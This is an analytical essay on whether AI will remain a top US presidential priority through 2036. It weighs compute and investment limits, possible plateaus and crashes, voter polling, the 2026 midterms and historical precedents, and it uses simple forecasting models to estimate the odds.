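Developers have improved AI partly by training larger models with more computing power, but they can't keep increasing that power at the same rate for ever. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Much larger runs could require more than 40 per cent of America's electricity and more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could realistically make.

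Money for larger training runs could run out sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the largest run cost $3 million to $5 million in 2020 and that spending rose about 300-fold over the next five years. A similar rise by 2030 would bring the cost to around $500 billion. He doubted that technology companies could afford this and expected progress to taper off unless AI had transformed the economy by then. The companies have since found more money than many people expected, but $500 billion is still more than half of what the largest of them spent on data centres in 2026.

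Data may be less of a limit than it once seemed. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text in about 2024. If that happened, it did not stop AI from improving. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

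Kaplan's figures also make the limits on computing look less urgent. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than one two-thousandth of the computing power that Epoch AI thought feasible for a single training run in 2030. Anthropic improved them mainly by using computing power more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a year after a model is built, developers can match it with one-sixth of the computing power.

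A rough calculation shows how much an end to the investment boom would slow progress. According to Grunewald's 2023 figures, spending on training runs was doubling every six to ten months, and the computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every 2.1 years. If spending doubles every eight months, computing power per run grows about 3.9-fold a year. The table shows this growth multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

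| Scenario | Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 3.9 times | 6 times | 24 times | 2.2 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.4 times | 6 times | 8.3 times | 3.3 |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms improve more slowly | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times | 6.8 |

If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, a gain that now takes just over two years would take just over three. A president probably wouldn't notice that slowdown. The third row is closer to a plateau, and a crash could cause it because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers could also run out of good ideas, though AI systems that help with research make this less likely.

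The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect a plateau in technical progress in the next year or two, but progress could still plateau before 2036. Ten years is a long time for any method to keep improving sixfold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency might bring only a modest gain in usefulness.

### How a plateau would affect governments

In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) argued that a plateau would make governments complacent. With few new abilities or kinds of harm to respond to, politicians would feel relieved and lose interest in regulation. Industry would press them to remove safeguards in the hope of restarting progress. People who had warned of fast-growing dangers would seem to have raised false alarms, and officials might ignore their next warning.

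Meanwhile, the conditions for faster change would build up. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, because many industries besides AI pay for better chips. When somebody found a better method, developers could immediately use it on a much larger scale. Leicht asks readers to imagine that the first large language models had arrived when computing was 100 times cheaper. More people and companies would also depend on AI by then, so new models would spread quickly and any flaws would do more damage. These models might carry different risks from the ones regulators had learned to handle.

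The argument about cheaper computing is weaker over ten years than Leicht's example suggests. If prices halve every 2.1 years, computing would become about five times cheaper during a five-year plateau, and a hundredfold fall would take fourteen years. Adoption is a stronger argument, because most companies still use AI only lightly and could keep adopting existing tools throughout a plateau.

Even if models stopped improving, wider use would lead to faults and break-ins involving AI at more hospitals, banks and schools. Ministers would have plenty to do, but specialist agencies could handle most of the incidents without the head of government, as they do with thefts of personal data.

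The public and the government might also disagree about whether AI progress had plateaued. If more developers withheld their best models from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, consumers would see little improvement while intelligence agencies saw a great deal. AI could then become less important to voters but still take up a president's time.

Leicht proposes giving regulators enough expertise and access to follow the technology whether or not it is in the news. Staff who can spot the end of a plateau could bring AI back to a leader's attention sooner. If AI progress plateaued in 2029 and sped up again in 2033, AI could lose its rank and regain it within the ten years. A plateau that began in 2033 would be more likely to leave AI ranked low in 2036.

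### A crash and a plateau together

A crash and a plateau can also cause each other. Investors would sell if models stopped improving, and developers with less money would run fewer experiments. The table gives a judgement of how each combination would affect AI's rank in a country like the United States.

| | Investment holds up | Investors pull out |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving quickly | AI probably stays in the top tier | Leaders deal with debts and job losses first, then security concerns probably keep AI near the top |
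| AI improves slowly | AI gradually moves to agencies and separate departments | AI is most likely to lose its rank, once any rescue is over |

A market crash and a slowdown in technical progress would lower AI's rank more together than either would alone. Dangerous models would still exist after a crash, and if progress slowed without one, a large industry would still have money and access to the White House. If both happened, the companies would have less influence, officials would see fewer new dangers, and a new president could drop the subject with little political risk. Fear of China would still be a reason to keep AI a priority, but with weaker American companies and slower progress, it would be harder to argue that the race was about to be won or lost.

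## Voters, elections and competing crises

Few voters would punish a new president for dropping AI as a priority. In September 2026, 1 per cent of Americans named "advancement of computers/technology" as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a table of monthly polls. Thirty per cent named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent the cost of living and 10 per cent immigration. The technology figure stayed at or below 1 per cent from March to September, even though Trump signed an executive order on advanced models and an accord with six AI companies during that period.

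### Why polls disagree about AI

Gallup lets people answer in their own words. Most give only one or two answers, so AI is counted only if it is among the first things that come to mind. In a sample of about 1,000, 1 per cent is roughly ten people. Gallup then sorts the answers into categories, which may hide some concern about AI. Someone who blames AI for a lost job might be counted under unemployment, and someone who blames data centres for a high electricity bill might be counted under the cost of living. Unemployment also drew only 1 per cent, so that category can't include many people worried about AI.

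Including AI in a poll's list of issues reminds voters of it, but makes little difference to how many choose it if they must pick their top priorities. A July poll for the news outlet Puck (2026) asked voters to choose their top two issues from a list of 16. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that in May, 1 per cent of likely voters in battleground districts picked AI as the top priority for Congress.

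The figures are much higher when people rate each issue separately, because they can call both AI and the economy important. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects several such results from the weeks before the November elections, which are shown in the last three rows of the table.

| What pollsters asked in 2026 | AI or technology | For comparison |
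|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem (Gallup, September) | 1% | 30% government |
| Choose your top two issues from a list (Puck, July) | 4% | 45% cost of living |
| Is this among the most important issues for your vote? (AP-NORC, October) | 35% | 85% economy |
| Is this extremely important to your vote? (Gallup's midterm survey, October) | 30%, for data-centre construction | 47% Iran |
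| Are AI guardrails important? (Quinnipiac, September) | 91% | No competing issue |

Even small changes in a poll's wording affect how many voters rate an issue as important. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) puts the figure at 50 per cent when the wording was "extremely important". It therefore makes sense to compare AI only with other issues in the same poll. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's midterm survey.

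*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of American workers worried in September that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Yet hardly anyone that month named technology or unemployment as the country's main problem. People can fear for their own jobs and still think the government is the bigger problem for the country.

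Pollsters also decide whether to ask about AI at all. In April, the Pew Research Center asked about 13 national problems, from money in politics to terrorism, but not about AI (Gracia and Shepard 2026, table in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). In late November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked its usual question about the most important issue, as well as whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more. The two AI questions measure which way opinion leans, so a large majority for more regulation would not mean that respondents ranked AI high among issues.

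Survey questions that force a choice among issues are the better guide to whether voters would insist on AI, because a president has to choose too. Ratings are more useful for judging how many people a campaigner could win over after a serious incident.

### Whether low salience makes AI's rank fragile

Voters did not put AI in the top tier of government priorities, so their loss of interest alone would not remove it. Public interest starts at only 1 per cent in Gallup's figures, which leaves little room for the decline described in Downs's cycle. Security officials, executives and presidential advisers raised AI's rank, and they have their own reasons to keep it high that don't depend on public opinion.

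Because AI matters little to most voters, its priority doesn't depend on holding the public's interest, but few voters would punish a leader for neglecting it. Presidents keep personal command of nuclear weapons despite low public interest because nobody else has the authority to order their use. No such rule applies to AI. A president who handed it to the Commerce Department would break no law and probably lose few votes, so AI could lose its rank when a new leader takes office.

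Members of Congress face little pressure from voters over AI, judging by what their staff believe. In Punchbowl News' April survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93 per cent expected inflation to be.

Public concern about AI could still become more forceful. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. But Barberá and colleagues found that legislators respond more to their own party's supporters than to the general public, and neither party has made AI its own issue yet. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy in July.

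Climate change is a warning of what could happen if one party claimed AI as its issue. In Pew's April survey, 63 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans called climate change a very big problem. Committed supporters keep pressing a partisan issue like this, but its priority in the White House depends on which party won the last election. If AI became as partisan, it would be harder to forget but more likely to lose priority whenever the presidency changed parties.

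### AI in the November 2026 elections

The clearest votes on AI were about data centres. CNBC counted 41 data-centre measures on local ballots in 10 states on 3 November, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

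Polls had pointed to this result for months. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and that 48 per cent of all adults were strongly opposed. The best evidence of a change comes from Politico's *Poll* (2026), which repeated the same question over the year. The share of Americans who opposed a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28 per cent in January to 50 per cent in October. Support for building data centres slightly helped a candidate in January but was a handicap by October. Worry about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

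Yet NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *Survey* (2026) reported that registered voters in five battleground states did not consider data centres a major priority when choosing a candidate. This is consistent with the ballot results because a ballot measure works like a rating question, in which a voter can reject a data centre without giving up anything else. When choosing a member of Congress, the same voter has to weigh data centres against health care, prices and the president. Nearly two-thirds of registered voters told Pew Research Center in July that they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote for or against Trump, so the national result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

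The backlash makes politicians pay more attention to AI, but pushes many of them towards restricting it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports that nearly 55 per cent of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement want companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, but only 29 per cent would support a data centre within 10 miles of home. Among Democrats, 4 per cent would support one nearby and 80 per cent would oppose it. A president who responded to these voters could spend as much time on AI as Trump does while trying to limit data centre construction. The dispute could also become one about electricity and land, which governors, councils and utility regulators would mostly handle.

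AI companies and their opponents both put money into the elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and is backed by more than $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

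Campaign money can raise an issue's rank in Congress without making voters care about it. The cryptocurrency industry did this in 2024 through a super PAC called Fairshake, which spent well over $100 million, mostly on advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. The next Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, within seven months of taking office. Trump also supported the law, so the money doesn't fully explain why it passed. AI money, by contrast, supports both sides, which makes quick agreement less likely but gives members of both parties a reason to keep following the subject.

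Democrats won control of Congress, and from January 2027 they will decide which hearings to hold and whom to summon. They will probably examine data centres, AI companies' safety promises and the officials who oversee them. That would increase congressional attention to AI and make policy less friendly to the industry. But their voters may prefer other investigations. In the Puck poll, 30 per cent of voters chose political corruption as one of their top two issues, more than seven times as many as chose AI.

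The result also threatens the largest request for AI money, the Pentagon's $46 billion for AI computing, which depends on reconciliation and so needs a majority in both houses. Unless the outgoing Congress passes the money before January, the administration will need Democratic votes for it. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto AI bills, so the next Congress is more likely to expose and delay his AI policies than to set a new national policy.

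### How other crises take a leader's time

A crisis lowers the priority of other issues because it needs the same few senior officials. Trump's AI task force includes the defence secretary, the treasury secretary and the director of national intelligence. A war takes up the time of the defence secretary and the intelligence director, and a banking crisis would take up the treasury secretary's. Their deputies can keep AI work going, but they can't as easily settle disputes between departments or get time with the president.

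Within days, the war with Iran changed what Americans worried about. The United States and Israel launched strikes on 28 February 2026 (Fox 13 News, *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*). By early March, 29 per cent of registered voters named Iran or foreign policy as their top issue, while only 2 per cent named ICE, the immigration enforcement agency (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Napolitan's pollster, Scott Rasmussen, said that foreign policy normally "barely gets mentioned". Napolitan News Service found that the war and foreign policy were still the top answer among Democrats in mid-April.

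Immigration fell in Gallup's polls at the same time, from 20 per cent in February to 8 per cent in May. The war probably explains only part of this drop. Immigration was at 10 per cent in January, according to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026), so February's figure was a spike that might have faded anyway.

AI mostly remained a White House priority during the war. The post of AI czar stayed empty for months, which may mean the president's staff were busy elsewhere, but Trump still signed the June order and the September accord while the war was one of voters' leading concerns. This suggests AI could remain a priority through other crises, but it is only one case, under a president with an unusual personal interest in AI and in a year when AI kept making news.

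Older polls suggest that voters return to their usual concerns fairly quickly after a crisis. Just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, 39 per cent of Americans named an economic issue as the country's most important problem. The figure fell to 20 per cent in October and was back to 40 by February 2002. Similarly, after the Paris attacks of November 2015, mentions of economic issues fell from 39 to 21 per cent and recovered within three months. Leaders can stay occupied with a crisis for much longer. George W. Bush spent most of the seven years after the 2001 attacks on terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

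The economy also has an advantage over AI in holding voters' attention, because people notice prices and wages every week. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy was the most commonly named problem in the 107 countries Gallup surveyed in 2025. Inflation might increase attention to AI if voters blame data centres for their electricity bills. Khatib cites official figures showing that energy prices rose 20.4 per cent in the year to September 2026, though the war gave voters another obvious explanation.

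Work on a low-priority issue can continue during a pandemic because it does not need the attention of a country's leaders. In 2020, Covid-19 dominated the work of nearly every government, yet Congress still passed the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research. AI was then a matter for specialists, who could finish the text without the president. The act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Trump had vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, but Congress overrode him. A pandemic today would compete with AI for the president's time, so AI could fall further down the list of priorities than it could have in 2020.

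### When action brings relief

Leaders can also lose interest in an issue because they have already acted on it. For example, 55 per cent of registered US voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote in June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Congress passed a gun law the same month. By October the figure had fallen to 38 per cent, while no other issue's importance had changed by a statistically meaningful amount (Gallup, 2022).

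The new law may have reassured some voters, but the shock of the shooting would also have worn off without it, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each contributed to the fall in concern. The fall does show that a burst of public concern may give legislators little time to act. A major AI law passed after an incident could reassure a president as well as voters.

Simulation games offer weaker evidence about how governments handle AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies racing to build radically more powerful AI. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours. An expert in eliciting judgements then interviewed the three senior facilitators, who reported that governments in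 the game made policy slowly and usually in reaction to events. If real governments behave the same way, their interest in AI will depend on new incidents and could lapse during a quiet period after a major law.

A game can't show how often real governments would behave this way. The evidence comes from three facilitators' judgement of games they ran themselves, and the players had come to spend a few hours on AI, without real voters or a real war to deal with. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other, which is a reason to doubt how well the players imitated real leaders.

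The facilitators also concluded that American elections disrupt long-term AI strategy, and that a transfer of power to the right can set policy back. Trump won the presidency four months after the last of these games. He revoked Biden's AI order in his first week, which fits that conclusion, but then spent more of his own time on AI than Biden had.

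## Estimating the chance that AI keeps its rank for ten years

To estimate the chance that AI keeps its rank, a forecaster can start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often an outcome occurs. Four American cases resemble AI in useful ways: the space programme of the 1960s, nanotechnology, counter-terrorism after 2001 and cybersecurity.

### What happened to four earlier priorities

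John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, and the government formally gave the programme its highest national priority. Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, notes that Kennedy paid little attention to polls showing that most Americans opposed the cost, because his reasons were geopolitical. In 1966 NASA received nearly 4.4 per cent of all federal spending and 19 per cent of non-defence discretionary spending, the civilian money that Congress approves each year.

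NASA's share of that civilian money had fallen to about 8 per cent by January 1969, six months before the first Moon landing. The share fell partly because developing spacecraft costs far more than operating them (Callahan, 2014). But Lyndon Johnson had also refused to approve any of NASA's plans for the years after the landing.

Richard Nixon then rejected a proposal to prepare for a Mars mission. In *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program*, Nixon (1970) said that space must become "a normal and regular part of our national life" and compete for money with other national priorities. He had lost interest by then, and slept through the launch of Apollo 15 the following year. NASA survived, but The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget* puts its 2026 funding at $24.4 billion, or 0.36 per cent of federal spending, about a twelfth of its share in 1966. Space had been a top-tier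 priority for about nine years.

Space stopped being a top government priority once the United States had met its goal. AI has no agreed endpoint, though a clear victory over China might similarly lower its priority.

Bill Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to support nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. It started with $464 million a year. The request for 2008 was $1.45 billion, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Research and Development Funding in the President's 2008 Budget*. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives the same figure for 2026. Prices rose by about half between those years, so the money would buy roughly a third less. Joe Biden had asked for over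 $2.2 billion for 2025, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget*.

Nanotechnology succeeded, and manufacturers used it in Covid-19 vaccines and computer chips, but that success made a special programme harder to justify. In 2023 the president's science advisers recommended ending or substantially rewriting the law behind the initiative. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* opposed ending it, but acknowledged a perception that the field was mature and no longer needed coordination. Twenty federal bodies still take part, and the 2026 budget document justifies their work partly by its value to AI.

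Presidents endorsed the nanotechnology initiative but did not run it, so nanotechnology was never a top-tier priority and shouldn't count as a case of one losing its rank. It is still a good example of how governments treat a technology that works.

Counter-terrorism was clearly a top government priority. After the attacks of September 2001 it took up most of George W. Bush's presidency, and a decade later Barack Obama was still personally approving some drone strikes. A study group at the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, estimated that American spending on counter-terrorism, including the wars, peaked at $260 billion in 2008 and fell to $175 billion by 2017. In January 2018 the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy put competition with other states ahead of terrorism. Counter-terrorism had been at or near the top for about sixteen years. It lost its place to rivalry with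 China, which now helps keep AI a top priority.

Cybersecurity has stayed on the agenda because attackers keep finding new methods. Bush launched a national initiative in January 2008, Obama requested more than $19 billion for 2017, and Congress created the post of national cyber director in 2021. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). But agencies handle most cybersecurity work, and presidents mainly step in after an attack as disruptive as the one on Colonial Pipeline. Cybersecurity has therefore been an important issue for nearly two decades, but mostly just below the top tier.

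### Whether absorption counts as a fall

Absorption means an issue stops being a top priority because every ministry now handles it. This happened to computers and largely to nanotechnology. Space looks more like a demotion, although Nixon described it in terms of absorption, because one agency still did most of the civilian work and its share of the budget kept shrinking.

If a top-tier priority is one that the head of government handles personally, AI falls in rank when departments absorb the work on it, though this is very different from neglect. In 2036, the health and energy departments might each have 500 people working on AI while the president hardly mentions it. For a doctoral student who wants a job in AI policy, that could be better than a small White House office with a famous chair. It would be worse for a donor whose institute advises presidents, or for anyone who needs somebody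 with the authority to overrule the Pentagon.

An outsider could tell the two apart by looking at what happens after a central AI office closes. If departments then hire their own AI staff and keep issuing rules, they have absorbed the issue. If the staff leave and nobody replaces them, the government has dropped it.

Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5 per cent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. If they are right, the president is less likely to be able to hand AI over to these institutions smoothly, but a president who is tired of the subject can hand it over anyway.

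### How the choice of cases biases the result

Only space and counter-terrorism clearly reached the top tier. AI has been there for about four years, so the natural comparison is with each of them at the same age. Space reached that age in 1965 and had lost its rank well before 1975. Counter-terrorism reached it in 2005 and had arguably kept its rank in 2015, when Obama was fighting Islamic State. That is a 50 per cent success rate, but with only two cases the figure is almost useless.

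Adding a single case changes the estimate a lot. Containing the Soviet Union remained a priority for about forty years, so including it gives two successes in three. The energy crisis that began in 1973 had faded by the mid-1980s, so including that instead gives one in three. A forecaster can get almost any result by choosing cases, even without meaning to.

The estimate also depends on the type of past priority AI is compared with. Governments chose to go to the Moon and could choose to stop, but terrorists and hackers could continue whatever governments decided. AI is both a technology that governments promote and a source of threats, so people will choose different comparisons depending on whether they think of it mainly as a research programme or as a danger. Comparisons with research programmes make its rank look more fragile than comparisons with threats do.

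A less obvious bias comes from mixing long and short priorities. Suppose the presidential agenda has two places for twenty years. One issue holds the first place throughout, and ten issues hold the second for two years each. Only one of the eleven issues lasted, but it made up half of the agenda on any given day. A list of every issue that ever reached the top therefore underestimates how long a current priority is likely to last.

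There is also a bias in the other direction. People tend to ask whether an issue will last when it is attracting the most attention, as AI is in late 2026, and attention is more likely to fall than rise after a peak.

### Illustration 1: judging by how long AI has lasted

A simple calculation avoids choosing cases. It is scale-free, meaning it assumes no typical lifespan for a priority, and it treats today as a random moment in AI's time as a top priority. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized this kind of reasoning in 1993.

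Call the time that AI has already spent at the top T, and its eventual total L. If today is a random moment, T/L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. AI will last at least ten more years only if L is at least T + 10, which means that T/L is no more than T/(T + 10). So:

chance of ten more years = T/(T + 10)

If AI's high rank began four years ago, with ChatGPT, the chance is 4/14, or 29 per cent. If it began ten years ago, with the first national strategies, the chance is 10/20, or 50 per cent. Four years fits better, because science advisers and industry ministries handled most AI policy before ChatGPT.

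Under the same formula, much of the risk falls in the next few years. After four years as a top priority, AI has a 67 per cent chance of remaining one for two more, until roughly when the next president takes office. If it does, its chance of lasting a further ten years rises to 6/16, or 38 per cent.

The method uses only how long AI has been a top priority, so it would give the same estimate for a war or a slogan that had been one for four years. It also relies on treating today as a random moment in that period, which is wrong if people mostly ask the question when the priority is at its peak. And the formula gives only the chance that AI keeps its rank without a break, although AI could lose its rank in 2030 and regain it by 2036.

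### Illustration 2: losing rank and regaining it

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a priority still in place loses its rank. This example assumes a hazard rate of 10 per cent for AI and, once AI has lost its rank, a 20 per cent chance per year of regaining it. Both are treated as continuous rates, so a change can come at any time during the year.

The chance of ten unbroken years is e^(−0.1 × 10), or 37 per cent. To find the chance that AI is in the top tier at the end of the decade, whatever happened in between, call the rate of loss h and the rate of recovery r:

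chance of top rank after ten years = r/(h + r) + [h/(h + r)] × e^(−10(h + r))

With these rates, the chance that AI holds its rank in 2036 is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.050, or about 68 per cent. This is 31 points higher than the chance that AI never loses its rank, because it includes futures in which AI loses its rank at least once but has it again in 2036.

| Yearly rate of losing rank | Yearly rate of regaining it | Unbroken for ten years | In the top tier after ten years |
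|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 61% | 82% |
| 10% | 20% | 37% | 68% |
| 10% | 5% | 37% | 48% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 51% |
| 20% | 5% | 14% | 27% |

A 10 per cent annual rate of loss is close to the rate in the two clear cases, space and counter-terrorism. Between them they spent about 25 years at the top and each lost its rank once, which is 8 per cent a year. The recovery rate is much harder to justify. Presidents have returned to cybersecurity repeatedly, but space has not regained its rank in more than fifty years. A low recovery rate would be appropriate for AI if new models stopped producing new dangers.

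The actual risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly across the decade. If AI had a 30 per cent chance of losing its rank at the start of each new presidential term, in 2029 and 2033, and about a 3 per cent chance a year the rest of the time, its chance of keeping that rank for the whole decade would still be 37 per cent. On those figures, AI could hold its rank for two years and then lose it within weeks of an inauguration.

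### Illustration 3: adding up separate causes

Another approach is to estimate how likely each possible cause is to occur and, if it does, how likely it is to leave AI outside the top tier in late 2036. Multiplying the two probabilities gives each cause's contribution. All the inputs in the table are judgements for the United States, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Cause | Chance that it happens by 2036 | Chance that it then leaves AI outside the top tier | Combined |
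|---|---|---|---|
| A new president has other priorities | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Technical progress reaches a plateau | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| AI shares crash | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Another crisis dominates in 2036 | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Departments become able to absorb AI | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| AI's economic effect is weak | 40% | 5% | 2% |

The economic figure is uncertain partly because disappointment depends on what people expected. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about AI's effect on the American economy. The median person in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. That growth rate would disappoint a president who had promised a boom, but not most forecasters.

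The combined figures add up to 51.5 per cent, but this sum counts some futures twice, because more than one cause can push AI out. If the causes are independent, the chance that none of them pushes AI out is 0.875 × 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.86 × 0.98, or 58 per cent. If absorption isn't counted as a fall, leaving out that row raises the result to 67 per cent.

The causes are not really independent. A plateau would make a crash more likely, and a new president would find it easier to drop AI after either. Suppose that in half of all possible futures each cause is twice as likely to push AI out, and in the other half none of them does. On average, each cause is as likely as before to push AI out, but AI's chance of keeping its rank rises from 58 to 66 per cent. It rises because the causes now coincide more often, and a future in which several of them would push AI out still counts as only one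 loss.

Causes can also do more harm together than separately, which lowers AI's chance of keeping its rank. Suppose that every plateau brings a crash, and that the two together would push AI out 70 per cent of the time. Their combined chance of pushing AI out is then 23 per cent (30 per cent × 70 per cent for a plateau with a crash, plus 20 per cent × 10 per cent for a crash without a plateau), compared with 16 per cent if they were independent. If the other four causes are unchanged, AI's chance of keeping its rank falls to 53 per cent.

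When two causes tend to occur together, the forecaster still has to judge whether the second would lower AI's rank further, as it probably would with a crash and a plateau.

### What forecasters expect from voters

Public forecasts rarely concern how a president will spend time in 2036. The closest ones ask about elections, markets and the technology.

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects median forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On 26 June 2026 it listed a 73 per cent chance that AI would become "a top 3 political issue for voters" by December 2028 and a 68 per cent chance that it would be "among top 5 voter issues for the 2028 election". Any issue in the top three is also in the top five, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first unless the two questions measure different things.

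Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* has broader criteria than its title suggests, which makes a yes more likely. It ranks issues by the share of people in Gallup polls who call each one extremely or very important, and it counts autonomous weapons and job losses caused by AI as part of the AI issue. Traders put the chance of a yes at 66 per cent in early 2026. Because people can give several issues the same rating, AI could reach the top five without many voters putting it ahead of prices or health care.

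Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* is a harder test. It forecasts the share of Americans who will name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem in January 2028. The estimate fell from 19.3 per cent in August 2025 to 11.7 per cent in July 2026. Gallup's figure was 1 per cent in September 2026, so even the lower estimate requires a roughly twelvefold rise in sixteen months. A jump of that kind has happened, but only because of the war with Iran.

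Manifold's traders were also confident about a vaguer comparison, giving an 80 per cent chance in December 2025 that AI would be at least as big a political issue as abortion in 2028 (*In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*). The question's writer will decide the answer from election talk, interest-group money and the general political conversation.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy "will be the most important issue" in the 2028 presidential election. McGuire argues that the abilities of leading models double about every four months, so they would be 250 times greater by the election, and that by then job losses and dangerous uses would affect voters personally. In *Everything converges in 2028* (2026), Axios expects candidates who oppose AI to emerge in both parties. If that happens, the next president will find AI harder to ignore and may want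 to restrict it.

These forecasts should be treated with some caution. The AI Digest list also gave a 58 per cent chance that AI would become a central issue in the 2026 midterms. Voters rejected data centres on local ballots, but hardly any named AI as the country's main problem.

### Forecasts of a crash or an AI winter

Forecasts of trouble in the AI industry range from about 4 to 29 per cent, largely because forecasters define trouble differently. Grunewald gave a 5 per cent chance that yearly global investment would halve by 2030. AI Digest listed a 29 per cent chance that the "AI investment bubble bursts" by December 2027. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus bet on a crash by the end of 2026 at odds implying a chance of about 17 per cent. Remmelt put the chance at about 25 per cent and Marcus at about 4.

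Traders have had trouble agreeing on what would count as the AI bubble popping. In the comments on Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028*, one person feared that a few prominent news stories calling some event the end of the bubble would be enough. Another suggested a fall in three AI stocks for three months, or two quarters of lower funding and valuations.

A fall in three stocks would be weak evidence about AI's rank, since a president might respond by becoming more involved. A downturn that met Grunewald's definition would be more relevant, but it would also have to last. *What happens if we have another AI winter* points out that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build very advanced AI, not chatbots, so a funding crunch might slow them without changing their aim. Security officials would then still have a reason to monitor their work.

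### Forecasts of advanced AI and serious harm

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, differ by about twenty years. In October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. In April and May the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, said 2047.

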